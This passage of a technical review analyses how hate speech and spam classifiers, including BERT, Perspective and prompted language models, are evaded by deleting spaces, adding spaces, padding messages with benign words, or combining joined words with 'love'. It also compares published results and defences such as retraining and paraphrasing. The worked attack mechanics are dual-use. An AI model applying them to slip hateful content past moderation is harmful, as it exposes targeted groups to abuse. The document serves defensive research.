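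|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion | 140 | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| Very negative description | 140 | 88.6 | 84.3 | 95.7 |
| Dehumanisation | 140 | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 |
| Direct threat | 133 | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 |
| Threat worded as what "we should" do | 140 | 91.4 | 83.6 | 100.0 |
| **Missing word boundary** | 141 | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 |
| **Added spaces** | 173 | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 |

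On the five plain tests combined, the two BERT models and Perspective got about 89%, 83% and 99% right. Their scores were 21, 32 and 18 percentage points lower when word boundaries were missing. When spaces were added, scores were about 46 points lower for both BERT models and 25 points lower for Perspective. A fourth system, the commercial filter SiftNinja, flagged only 9% of the hateful cases in HateCheck, so its results on spacing mean little.

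These gaps probably overstate the effect of the spacing, because the altered cases are not all respaced copies of the plain ones. A template filled with seven group names yields seven cases, but neither 141 nor 173 is a multiple of seven, so some cases must come from elsewhere. These may well contain slurs, which have their own templates, and the three models classified only 60.4%, 41.0% and 66.0% of slur cases correctly even with normal spelling.

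Comparing BERT's 68.1% with the 2018 results does not show how much the subword tokenizer helped, because the two tests removed different numbers of spaces. In the 2018 test, word-based models trained on the same tweets caught practically nothing, but the messages had no spaces at all. A HateCheck sentence joins only two words, so a word-based model would lose those two and could still use the others. HateCheck does not test how BERT would do on a fully joined message. Its scores would very likely be lower, because such a message has more places where a piece can straddle two words.

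The two BERT models share a tokenizer but differ by 17 points on missing boundaries. Part of that gap existed before any spaces were deleted, since the model trained on Founta's tweets also did worse on most of the plain tests. The rest may come from what each model learned to treat as evidence of hate speech. The researchers also used WordSegment to split hashtags in the training tweets, which removed natural examples of joined words and could have hurt both models. The joined words in the test sentences had no hash sign, so they were not split in the same way.

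The poor results on added spaces make sense because the tokenizer splits text at spaces first, so "h a t e" can only become four single letters, whatever the vocabulary contains. A joined string can still be split into longer pieces. BERT could still use context to combine the single letters, but they occur in so many settings that they provide little information about the word.

### Tokenizers and noise in general language models

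Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the effect of tokenization directly, though on general language tasks and not on hate speech. They compared replacing random characters with dropping whole words. At equal rates of corruption, replacing characters changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much. Part of this gap arises because a text has several times more characters than words, so the same rate means more edits. At the 10% rate, each replaced character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while each dropped word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

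The reason is the same as for "ih" and "##ate". Changing one character makes the tokenizer split the surrounding word again, often into unrelated pieces, whereas dropping a word removes only that word's tokens.

To test this explanation, Tao and colleagues trained four models in the same way to score how similar two sentences are. Three of them (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) use subword tokenizers, and the fourth, CANINE, processes single characters. With 10% of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean-text performance, and the others kept 49% to 55%. When words were missing instead, all four kept 85% to 90%. This is good evidence that the splitting causes much of the damage, because the character model lost its advantage when the noise left the remaining words intact.

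Deleting a space should also change how the words are split, but unlike replacing a character, it leaves all the letters intact. The number of changed tokens is an imperfect guide to the harm an edit does. Tao and colleagues found that, for the same amount of change in the tokens, editing words shifted a model's representation of the sentence about three times as much as editing characters.

TokSuite includes a test of deleted spaces. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design and mix of training data but different tokenizers. They asked the models simple multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, in normal and altered spelling. When the English questions had no spaces, accuracy fell by an average of 17% relative to each model's accuracy on the normal version. A fall of that size would take a model from 95% correct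 to about 79%.

| Tokenizer | Type | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tekken | byte-pair encoding | 12% |
| XGLM | Unigram | 13% |
| TokenMonster | its own method, which looks ahead before splitting | 13% |
| GPT-2 | byte-pair encoding | 16% |
| ByT5 | single bytes | 18% |
| Aya | byte-pair encoding | 21% |
| Multilingual BERT | WordPiece | 24% |

The greedy tokenizer did worst, and the one that chooses the most probable split was among the best, as the toy example suggests. But this ranking is weak evidence, because the English set has only 40 basic questions, so a ten-point gap is about four questions. The tokenizers also differ in vocabulary size and in other ways, and those that use byte-pair encoding rank near both the top and the bottom.

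ByT5's result is more surprising because the model reads every letter separately, so a missing space cannot break a word into strange pieces. It still lost about as much performance as the average model. The character models of 2018 also lost a good part of their performance when the spaces were deleted. Models that read letter by letter evidently still need spaces to identify where words begin.

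The average loss from deleting spaces was far larger in Chinese, at 53%, but this figure is misleading because the Chinese questions in this test were written in Latin letters. That change alone, with the spaces left in, caused a 60% loss.

Larger models may lose less performance when spaces are deleted. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Averaged over all kinds of alteration, the performance loss changed little with size, from 26% for the two smaller models to 22% for the largest. The main exception was noise, the category that includes deleted spaces.

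Training on noisy text can also help. When Tao and colleagues included character noise in BERT's training, it kept 59% of its performance at the 10% rate, up from 52%. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest randomly varying how words are split during training. A model would then receive "hate" sometimes as one token and sometimes as "h" and "##ate", and could learn that both mean the same thing. They did not test this, and neither study shows how much such training would help a hate speech classifier with joined words.

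### Prompted language models

Many people now detect hate speech by giving a large language model a definition and asking whether a message fits it, instead of training a classifier. Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, for a yes-or-no answer on each of HateCheck's spacing tests. It got 99.3% of the English missing-boundary cases and all of the added-space cases right. GPT-3.5 also uses a subword tokenizer, so a model trained on enough text can still recognize hate speech when the words are broken into pieces.

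The results were less consistent in other languages. Das and colleagues found that accuracy on cases with missing word boundaries was 99.4% in German, 94.0% in French, 91.8% in Hindi and 83.5% in Polish. In Polish, the model scored at least 97.9% on the plainest kinds of hate, so the missing spaces do seem to have lowered its accuracy. It gave no usable answer in about 5% of the Polish cases with missing boundaries, and these counted as errors.

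Results also depend on the definition of hate speech in the prompt. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three smaller open models (Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5) with a range of definitions on HateCheck and two other datasets. The choice of definition affected performance, but not in the same way for every model. A score like GPT-3.5's is therefore specific to the model and prompt tested.

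Models from 2026 do very well on HateCheck as a whole. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four of them in September: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and harmless cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%.

An overall score this high doesn't show whether a model can read joined words, because the 141 missing-boundary cases make up only 5.5% of the hateful ones. A model could fail all of them and still reach a balanced accuracy of 97%. Hy4's mistakes are more informative. It missed 32 hateful statements about women, nine of which had altered spelling or spacing, but it flagged the same statements when they were about other groups. It could evidently read the altered text, so something other than the tokenizer led to those mistakes.

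All these scores call for caution because HateCheck has been public for years and newer models may have seen its cases in training. Melis and colleagues could rule this out only for Flan-T5.

The spacing tests also contain no harmless messages, so a model that flagged every oddly spaced text would get full marks on both. GPT-3.5 did lean towards flagging, and wrongly labelled as hateful about 41% of the insults aimed at an individual, which HateCheck does not count as hate speech. A fairer test would include messages like "Iloveyou" and check that the model doesn't flag them.

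## Adding benign words to a hateful message

Adding benign words leaves the hateful part of a message unchanged, including its spelling and spaces, so readers can understand it with little effort. The message gets past the classifier because the added words count as evidence for the ordinary class. A subword tokenizer doesn't prevent this, since it represents an added word such as "love" as a familiar word.

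### How added words outvote hateful ones

In the toy classifier, each word adds its weight to the score regardless of the other words. "I hate you" scores 2.4. "I hate you love" scores 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4, a probability of 0.60, so the classifier still flags it. Adding another word with a weight of −0.8 lowers the score to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40, so the classifier no longer flags the message. "Hate" still contributes +3.0, but the added words have brought the total below zero.

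Naive Bayes, for years the standard method in spam filters, shows where such weights can come from. It assumes that the words in a text occur independently of one another within each class. The odds that a text is hateful are then a product with one factor per word:

P(hateful | text) / P(ordinary | text) = [P(hateful) / P(ordinary)] × [P(w₁ | hateful) / P(w₁ | ordinary)] × … × [P(wₙ | hateful) / P(wₙ | ordinary)]

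Here P(w | hateful) is the share of hateful training texts that contain the word w. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds = log [P(hateful) / P(ordinary)] + log [P(w₁ | hateful) / P(w₁ | ordinary)] + … + log [P(wₙ | hateful) / P(wₙ | ordinary)]

This has the same form as the logistic regression score z, a bias plus one weight per word. If "hate" occurs in 20% of hateful training texts and 1% of ordinary ones, its weight is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. If "love" occurs in 1% of hateful texts and 7.4% of ordinary ones, its weight is about −2.0. Logistic regression training instead adjusts all the weights together to separate the two classes as well as possible.

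Enough benign words can therefore outweigh any amount of hateful evidence. If a text scores z above the threshold and the added words have an average weight of −w, adding more than z/w words will bring it below the threshold. For "I hate you", 25 words with a weight of −0.1 would be enough. Repeating a single word works only if the model counts occurrences. If it records only whether a word is present, a second "love" doesn't change the score, and the attacker has to find other words.

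Some models use each word's share of the text instead of its count, so even words with zero weight can hide a hateful message. Suppose the toy model worked this way, with its word weights tripled so that "I hate you" still scored 2.4. The three words would contribute 10.2 / 3 = 3.4 to the score. Adding eight words with zero weight would reduce that contribution to 10.2 / 11 = 0.93, too little to offset the bias of −1.0. This effect is called dilution, because the added words make the hateful words a smaller part of the text.

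A neural network does not give each word a fixed weight, so the derivation does not apply to it directly. In principle, a network could learn that "love" changes nothing when it follows "I hate you", but only experiments can show whether real networks do.

### Good word attacks on spam filters

Spammers padded their emails with harmless words years before anyone tested the idea on hate speech. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) simulated the worst case for a naive Bayes spam filter, in which the spammer knows all the filter's weights and can add up to about 20 words per message. On a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails, the filter missed 94 spam messages before the words were added and all 481 afterwards.

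Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights, so Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, estimated how well a spammer could do by guessing. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 emails labelled by Hotmail users, and set both to block 10% of legitimate mail. Part of that high rate came from users' labelling mistakes.

To compare the filters, they scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through. The table shows how many words that takes, based on the average weight of the words each method found.

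| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| Common in everyday English | 898 | 845 |
| Common in everyday English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| By querying the filter | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Many spammers were already adding random words, so an arbitrary word was more likely to come from spam than from a legitimate email. Adding common English words helped, but it took more of them than most emails contain.

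The figures of 112 and 149 assume that the spammer happened to choose the best source of words for each filter. Lowd and Meek tried four sources of everyday English. Words from Reuters news articles worked best against naive Bayes, where 112 were enough, but worst against logistic regression, where it took 735. A spammer using words from transcripts of spoken English would have needed 159 for naive Bayes and 256 for logistic regression.

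Querying means sending test messages to the filter and observing which ones it blocks. It reduced the number of words to 29 and 9, but finding such effective words took more than 60,000 test messages on average. That may be practical for a spammer who sends millions of emails, but it is hardly practical for someone who wants to post a few hateful comments.

Logistic regression missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes, so a test on unaltered emails would have favoured it. But it was easier to evade, and nine added words were enough to defeat it. Its greater accuracy came with more extreme weights. On the common scale, its most negative weight was −0.63, so one word supplied almost two thirds of what the median spam message needed to get past the filter. The most negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.13.

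### The 2018 tests on hate speech

Gröndahl and colleagues noted that adding benign words resembles good word attacks, which hate speech research had so far neglected. They used two attacks that append words to a message. The first appended 10 to 50 words chosen at random from the 1,000 most common in a large collection of books, excluding function words such as "the". The second appended common words from the training set's non-hateful class. The table gives F1 for the hateful class, with two columns for models retrained on texts with added words.

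| Model and training data | Unaltered | Common words | Non-hateful words | Common words, after retraining | Non-hateful words, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression (W) | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Character MLP (W) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| CNN+GRU (T1*) | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| CNN+GRU (T2) | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
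| CNN+GRU (T3) | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| LSTM (T2) | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Word logistic regression (T1) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Adding benign words hurt the character models more than deleting spaces did. If precision and recall both started at 0.75, a fall in F1 to 0.48 means the model flags about 39 of every 100 hateful texts instead of 75. By the same calculation, the LSTM went from flagging 70 to about 20 with common words and 11 with non-hateful ones. Knowing the training data lowered the character models' F1 by only another 0.01 or 0.02.

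Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that appending words affects character and word models about equally, but they tested the character models only on Wikipedia comments. Those comments averaged 84 words, while the tweets averaged 20. Thirty added words more than double the length of a typical tweet but lengthen a typical comment by only about a third, so character models might have done worse on padded tweets.

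Deleting spaces had reduced the scores of all five word-based models to almost zero. Appending words had much more varied effects. The CNN+GRU and the LSTM were trained on the same tweets in T2, but common words lowered the CNN+GRU's score by 0.12 and the LSTM's by 0.43. This may be because an LSTM reads text in order, so it has to retain information from the hateful message through 10 to 50 irrelevant words. Gröndahl and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two models also started from different word embeddings.

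The training data mattered at least as much as the design, since the CNN+GRU trained on T3 dropped to 0.18. That model associated the unknown token with ordinary text, so an added word could count as benign simply because it was absent from the training data.

### Why the three-class model barely moved

The word-based logistic regression trained on T1 is the model closest to the toy classifier, yet it lost only 0.02 with common words and 0.05 with non-hateful ones. Unlike the toy classifier, it has three classes: hate speech, offensive and neither. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that the largest class besides hate speech is "offensive", and common English words rarely indicate offensive language.

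A three-class logistic regression calculates a score for each class and picks the highest. Suppose a hateful tweet scores 3 for hate speech, 2 for offensive and −2 for neither (the numbers are invented). Appending 30 words that each add 0.1 to "neither" raises that score to 1, still the lowest of the three. The words don't raise the score for "offensive", which was only 1 point below hate speech.

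The model resists moderate padding because benign words support "neither", a class that starts far behind. In this example, however, 60 benign words would raise the score for "neither" to 4 and put it ahead. The model's scores also began low, at 0.50, so they had less room to fall than those of most other models. The CNN+GRU trained on T1*, which merges offensive and ordinary tweets into one class, did far worse on the same tweets. This is consistent with the explanation, though the two models also differ in design.

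### Inserting "love"

Khieu tested the same seven combinations with a single benign word, "love", placed at random positions in the text. The table also shows the scores after a repair that removes suspicious words.

| Model and training data | "Love" inserted | After the repair | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression (W) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Character MLP (W) | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
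| CNN+GRU (T1*) | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| CNN+GRU (T2) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| CNN+GRU (T3) | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| LSTM (T2) | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Word logistic regression (T1) | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Taken at face value, the results show that adding "love" lowered the models' scores about as much as adding 10 to 50 words from the non-hateful class. The LSTM's score fell to 0.14, compared with 0.15 in the 2018 study, and the three-class model's score fell to 0.43, compared with 0.45.

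This close match is a reason for caution, because Khieu had tuned the recreated attacks to the published results. Khieu also doesn't make clear how many copies of "love" were added to each text. One extra word in an 84-word comment is unlikely to lower a character model's score by 0.2, and when Gröndahl and colleagues added a single "love" to comments whose spaces had already been deleted, the character models' scores hardly fell any further. The scores show that repeating one well-chosen word can work as well as adding a varied list, but they are weak evidence that a single "love" is enough.

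### Repeating a comment's own words

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, tested padding on newer models, including BERT. They trained the models on about 159,000 Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw 2018 dataset and on 13,000 tweets from OffensEval 2019. The datasets' labels, "toxic" and "offensive" respectively, are broader than hate speech.

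To find toxic words, the researchers trained a logistic regression on a separate collection of 1.8 million comments. They kept the 50,000 words most strongly linked to toxicity and counted every other word as non-toxic. Their program then splits each comment at a random point, finds the longest run of non-toxic words in each part and repeats these runs, which they call distractors, at the end of the comment. A second edit disguises the toxic words by scrambling their letters, swapping in lookalike characters or misspelling them.

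| BERT's recall | Jigsaw 2018 | OffensEval 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.914 | 0.721 |
| Distractors only | 0.882 (−3.6%) | 0.650 (−9.8%) |
| Disguised words only | 0.608 (−33%) | 0.313 (−57%) |

Distractors hurt detection far less than disguised words did. Kurita and colleagues explain that disguising a toxic word removes the signal, while distractors only dilute it. BERT also seems far more robust to distractors than the 2018 LSTM, which lost most of its recall when Gröndahl and colleagues appended benign words.

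That comparison is too favorable to BERT, because the distractors are a much weaker test. They repeat words already in the comment that count as non-toxic only because they are missing from a list, so they may not be typical of harmless comments. In the toy classifier, repeating "you" would even raise the score, and in a model that records only whether a word is present, repetition would have no effect. The experiment therefore measures dilution and does not show how adding 30 words chosen because they are common in ordinary posts would affect BERT.

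Kurita and colleagues also built a model for disguised words. It uses a transformer that learns to recover the original word from its altered spelling and its context, then passes the result to an LSTM. On disguised words, the model lost 28% of its recall, compared with 52% for BERT. Distractors reduced its recall by 9.4% on the Wikipedia comments, more than twice BERT's loss, and Kurita and colleagues suggest that the LSTM may be responsible. But on the tweets the model lost 4.5%, less than half of BERT's loss, so they leave the question open.

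Averaging the two models' predictions worked better than using either model alone. With both edits applied to the Wikipedia comments, recall was 0.604 for BERT, 0.597 for the new model and 0.725 for their average.

### Whether readers still see the toxicity

Kurita and colleagues also tested human readers, which the 2018 study had not done. They took 200 Wikipedia comments, half of them toxic, and asked ten people to rate 80 comments each. Each version of a comment, original or altered, received two ratings, and nobody rated both versions of a comment.

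Readers rated the original more toxic than the altered version 14% of the time, and the overall difference was not significant at the 1% level. Kurita and colleagues conclude that their edits are unlikely to remove the toxicity for human readers.

The test supports this conclusion but is not very sensitive. Half of the comments were harmless before editing, so the edits could not make them less toxic. If the 14% refers to all 200 comments, it represents 28 comments, which could be concentrated among the 100 toxic ones. A non-significant result with two ratings per version cannot rule out a modest effect. The comments contained both kinds of edit, so the study does not isolate the effect of added words, although repeated phrases at the end of a comment are probably easier to read past than scrambled insults.

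### Later tests on transformers and language models

Few later studies repeat the 2018 test exactly, but several examine parts of the problem. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built a set of test cases modelled on HateCheck, including 440 plainly hateful statements followed by a positive emoji, such as a smiling face. Perspective classified 93% of these statements correctly both with and without the emoji. The emoji changed the accuracy of a transformer trained mainly on text by only about one percentage point.

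Kirk and colleagues attribute this apparent robustness to the models ignoring emoji. When they replaced the hateful statement with a friendly one about the same group and kept the positive emoji, Perspective got only 44% right and wrongly flagged the rest. After further training on emoji, the transformer did slightly worse on the hateful statements, at about 90%, but its final version scored between 89% and 93% across all the variants of this test. An emoji is also an imperfect substitute for a benign word. A raised-hands emoji after a hateful statement can celebrate it, so a model that interprets the emoji correctly should not rate the statement as less hateful because of it.

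The position of the added text can matter too. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested spam filters built on BERT and on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Before the attack, the BERT filter missed about 1% of the spam in a collection of company emails. Adding words or sentences typical of legitimate mail made it miss more, and the effect gradually weakened as the additions moved from the start of the message towards the end. If hate speech classifiers built on transformers behave in the same way, tests that only add words at the end underestimate how vulnerable those classifiers are.

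In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) studied dilution in prompted language models. They gave three open models (LLaMA-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral) numbered lists of up to 200 sentences and asked which ones were harmful. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added increasing numbers of harmless ones from the same datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments.

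As the number of harmless sentences grew, all three models found a smaller share of the harmful ones. Their precision also fell, which is partly to be expected because each extra harmless sentence is another chance for a false alarm. The models' estimates of how many sentences were harmful stayed close to the true number, so much of the difficulty was in identifying which ones. In lists of about 1,500 tokens, LLaMA-3 did best when the harmful sentences came first and worst when they came last.

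Dilution of a sum of word weights cannot explain the lost recall, because the models had to judge each sentence separately. A language model can apparently miss one hateful sentence among many harmless ones just because the text is long. But these models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and the sentences were random and unconnected. The task is also harder than deciding whether a text contains anything hateful, which requires finding only one hateful sentence.

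### Retraining on padded texts

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. To test it, they added words to each spam message one at a time, from a list of 1,000 good words found by querying, until the message passed or had received 100 words. In the most damaging version of the attack, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam than before, and logistic regression blocked 99.9% less. After retraining on padded messages, both filters blocked at least as much padded spam as they had blocked unpadded spam originally, or fell short by less than 0.2%.

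Retraining led to a similar recovery in the 2018 hate speech results. The four two-class models trained on W and T2 returned to within 0.08 of their original F1 scores, and the CNN+GRU trained on T3 returned to within 0.05. Khieu had declined to build such a defence, arguing that a model would have to train on every benign word and that these words would then lose their meaning.

Suppose a naive Bayes model is trained after random benign words are added to half of the texts in each class, and 30% of these additions include "love". The word then occurs in about 16% of hateful texts and 21% of ordinary ones, so its weight shrinks from −2.0 to −0.3. "I hate you love" now scores 2.1. As Khieu expected, "love" has lost most of its value as evidence, but the model can still use "hate" and every other word that was not used as padding. The F1 scores suggest that this loss is usually tolerable.

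Retraining can do more harm if only the unwanted messages contain the padding, as when a filter learns from real attacks. In the same example, "love" would still occur in 7.4% of ordinary texts, so its weight would rise to about +0.8. "I love you" would then score 0.2, and the toy model would flag it.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, demonstrated this effect on spam. They added about 100 common English words to every spam message in both the training and test data. The filter still caught practically all the spam, but its precision fell from 0.85 to 0.67, which corresponds to a rise from roughly 90 to 235 false alarms among their 2,412 legitimate emails. Removing uninformative words from the model's vocabulary raised precision to 0.94 without the added words and 0.84 with them, so the added words still lowered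 it.

The three-class model's F1 on texts padded with non-hateful words also fell with retraining, from 0.45 to 0.30. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to the model's training data, in which offensive tweets far outnumber hateful ones. They give a similar reason for the incomplete recovery of the CNN+GRU trained on T1*.

Kurita and colleagues found that training BERT on distractors raised its recall on distracted Wikipedia comments from 0.882 to 0.904, close to the original 0.914. Its recall on distracted tweets stayed at 0.650. Training on both distractors and disguised words lowered F1 on unaltered text, from 0.685 to 0.653 for the comments and from 0.730 to 0.685 for the tweets.

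In all these tests, the added words came from the same source as those in training, so the tests show only that a model can learn to ignore a known kind of padding. An attacker can switch to other words, and Lowd and Meek could only hope that filters would learn faster than spammers found new word lists.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds of a contest between a spammer and a spam filter and found that it never settled. Words that the spammer used heavily became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. By the next version of the filter, those words appeared mostly in legitimate mail, which made them useful to the spammer again.

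### Smaller weights

A developer can also limit how much any one word counts. Logistic regression training usually includes a penalty for large weights, and Lowd and Meek tried a stronger one. The spammer then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier than a naive Bayes filter to defeat by querying. They expected an even stronger penalty to reduce accuracy on unaltered mail.

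This penalty can only delay the attack because the score is additive. Halving every benign weight doubles the number of benign words the attacker needs, and readers will tolerate a fairly long harmless passage after a hateful sentence. The penalty also shrinks the weights of words like "hate", which lowers the score the attacker has to overcome. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) goes further and forbids negative weights.

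### Finding and removing the added words

Khieu's defense cleans the text before classification and does not change the classifier. A grammar checker flags words that do not fit the sentence, and the program deletes those that are neutral or positive in tone. In "I hate you love", the program should remove "love", leaving the original "I hate you". The defense brought every model back to within 0.05 of its score on unaltered text.

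The test was unusually favorable to the repair, because a word inserted at random nearly always breaks a sentence's grammar. A grammar checker would find nothing to flag in "I hate you. I love sunny days." In 2005, Lowd and Meek raised the same objection to detecting lists of good words, pointing out that a spammer could hide the words in ordinary paragraphs. Current language models make fluent filler even easier to produce.

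The repair can also damage harmless posts, many of which are already ungrammatical. The toy classifier gives "love you lots, hate the rain" a score of −0.2 and lets it through. If the grammar checker marks the missing subject as an error and the program deletes "love", the score rises to 1.8 and the classifier flags the message. Khieu warned of such false alarms and proposed applying the repair only after another classifier had recognised the attack. The classifiers built for this purpose did very well on Khieu's own attacks, but fluent additions would leave far fewer signs for them to detect.

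Dalvi and colleagues looked instead for a trace of the attack that does not depend on grammar. A spammer who wants to add as few words as possible stops as soon as the message gets through, so deleting any one of the added words would make the filter block it again. The padded "I hate you", which scores −0.4, fits this pattern because its score rises to 1.6 without "love" and to 0.4 without the other added word. "I love you" still scores −0.6 without "love", so it does not fit.

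Their filter estimates the probability that a message is spam disguised in this way. It missed 93 of the 481 padded spam messages, about as many as the ordinary filter missed on unpadded spam, and blocked no legitimate mail. However, this result depends on the spammer knowing the original filter exactly, adding the minimum number of words and being unaware that the filter has changed. Adding a few more words than necessary removes the pattern that the filter looks for.

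## Both edits at once: joined words followed by "love"

An attacker who deletes the spaces cannot know how the classifier treats the unknown token that remains, and one who adds benign words may need many of them. Gröndahl and colleagues therefore combined the two edits. They deleted every space in a hateful message and added the separate word "love" after it, which turns "I hate you" into "Ihateyou love".

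### Why one benign word is enough

In the toy classifier, "Ihateyou" is one unknown token with a weight of −0.2, and the remaining space lets the classifier recognise "love":

z = −1.0 + (−0.2) + (−2.0) = −3.2

With both edits, the probability of hate is 0.04. Joining the words had already lowered the score to −1.2, so "love" wasn't needed to evade detection. It would be needed if the detector had learned to treat the unknown token as a sign of hate, with a weight of +1.5, for example. The table gives each score with its probability in brackets.

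| Message | Unknown token at −0.2 | Unknown token at +1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2.4 (0.92) | 2.4 (0.92) |
| "I hate you love" | 0.4 (0.60) | 0.4 (0.60) |
| "Ihateyou" | −1.2 (0.23) | 0.5 (0.62) |
| "Ihateyou love" | −3.2 (0.04) | −1.5 (0.18) |

In the right-hand column, the toy flags the message after either edit alone and misses it only after both. Joining alone evades detection if the unknown token weighs less than +1.0, too little to overcome the bias. Adding "love" raises this limit to +3.0, so the toy would flag the message only if the unknown token weighed more than "hate".

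Joining the words also makes the length of the message irrelevant. If someone writes "I hate you" three times with normal spacing, the score is −1.0 + 3 × 3.4 = 9.2, and they must add "love" five times to bring it below zero. With all the spaces deleted, the three sentences become one unknown token, and adding one "love" brings the score to −3.2, as before.

The attack depends on the space before "love". Without it, "Ihateyoulove" is a single unknown token, which hides the benign word along with the hateful one. "Love" must also be in the model's vocabulary and count towards the ordinary class. Gröndahl and colleagues chose it by intuition, without consulting the models' weights. They added only one word to keep the message readable, and assumed readers would see that it was not part of the original.

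### Results on the seven models

The table gives F1 scores from the 2018 study and, in the last column, from Khieu's reconstruction of the attack.

| Model and training data | Unaltered | Spaces deleted | Both edits | Both edits (Khieu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression (W) | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Character MLP (W) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| CNN+GRU (T1*) | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
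| CNN+GRU (T2) | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU (T3) | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| LSTM (T2) | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Word logistic regression (T1) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The combined attack defeated all five word-based models, but deleting the spaces was enough by itself, evidently because these models classified a lone unknown token as ordinary. The experiment therefore shows that the combination works, but not that adding "love" contributes anything.

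The character models lost only another 0.01 or 0.02, which for the logistic regression means roughly two more missed comments per 100 hateful ones. This makes sense because a character model still uses the whole joined message. A comment of average length in W yields well over a thousand character n-grams, and a space followed by "love" adds only about 25. Gröndahl and colleagues expected more benign words to lower the scores further, as they had in the tests with normal spacing, but did not test this on joined text.

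The published table has two oddities that make little difference to the result. Gröndahl and colleagues labelled its scores as macro F1, but they must be F1 for the hateful class, as with Khieu's scores, because some are 0.00. The unaltered scores of the four word-based networks also differ from those in the study's main results. For example, the CNN+GRU trained on T3 has 0.78 in this table and 0.69 in the main results. Gröndahl and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could come from retraining the networks between the two tests. With either baseline, the models' scores fell to practically zero.

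In Khieu's version, adding "love" lowered the character models' scores by 0.07 more than joining alone, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 in the original. Khieu may have added more than one copy of the word. Khieu also doesn't specify which edit came first. If the program inserted "love" and then deleted all the spaces, the word-based models never received it as a separate word. Either way, the agreement with the 2018 scores is weak confirmation, as it is for Khieu's other recreated attacks.

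Khieu also combined deleted spaces with random letters added around every word. This lowered the character models' F1 to 0.04 and 0.02, far below their scores with "love". But it is doubtful whether the result still counts as evasion. With two random letters on each side of every word, "Ihateyou" would gain twelve letters, more than the eight in the original message. Khieu argued that readers can pick out a padded word in a normally spaced sentence, but did not test whether they can do so without the spaces.

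### Undoing the combination

A defender may not need to reverse both edits. If a word segmenter restores "I hate you love", the toy model flags it, because a single "love" is too weak to cancel "hate". Khieu had a repair for each edit but reported no results for either on the combined attack. A character model trained without spaces would recover the information lost by joining the words, but it would still count "love" as benign.

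Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a more general defence in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*. A language model paraphrases the incoming message several times, a classifier scores the original and each paraphrase, and the system averages the probabilities. The attacker has tuned one particular wording, which the paraphrases should replace while keeping the meaning.

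Suppose a language model restates "Ihateyou love" five times as "I hate you". The toy detector gives the original a probability of 0.04 and each restatement 0.92, so the average of all six is 0.77 and the system flags the message. If the restatements keep the extra word, as "I hate you love", each scores 0.60 and the average is just above 0.50. The defence handles the missing spaces well, but how well it handles both edits together depends on whether the language model drops "love". A model that can correctly restate a message with joined words could probably also judge it directly, which may be simpler.

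### Nine sentences on Perspective

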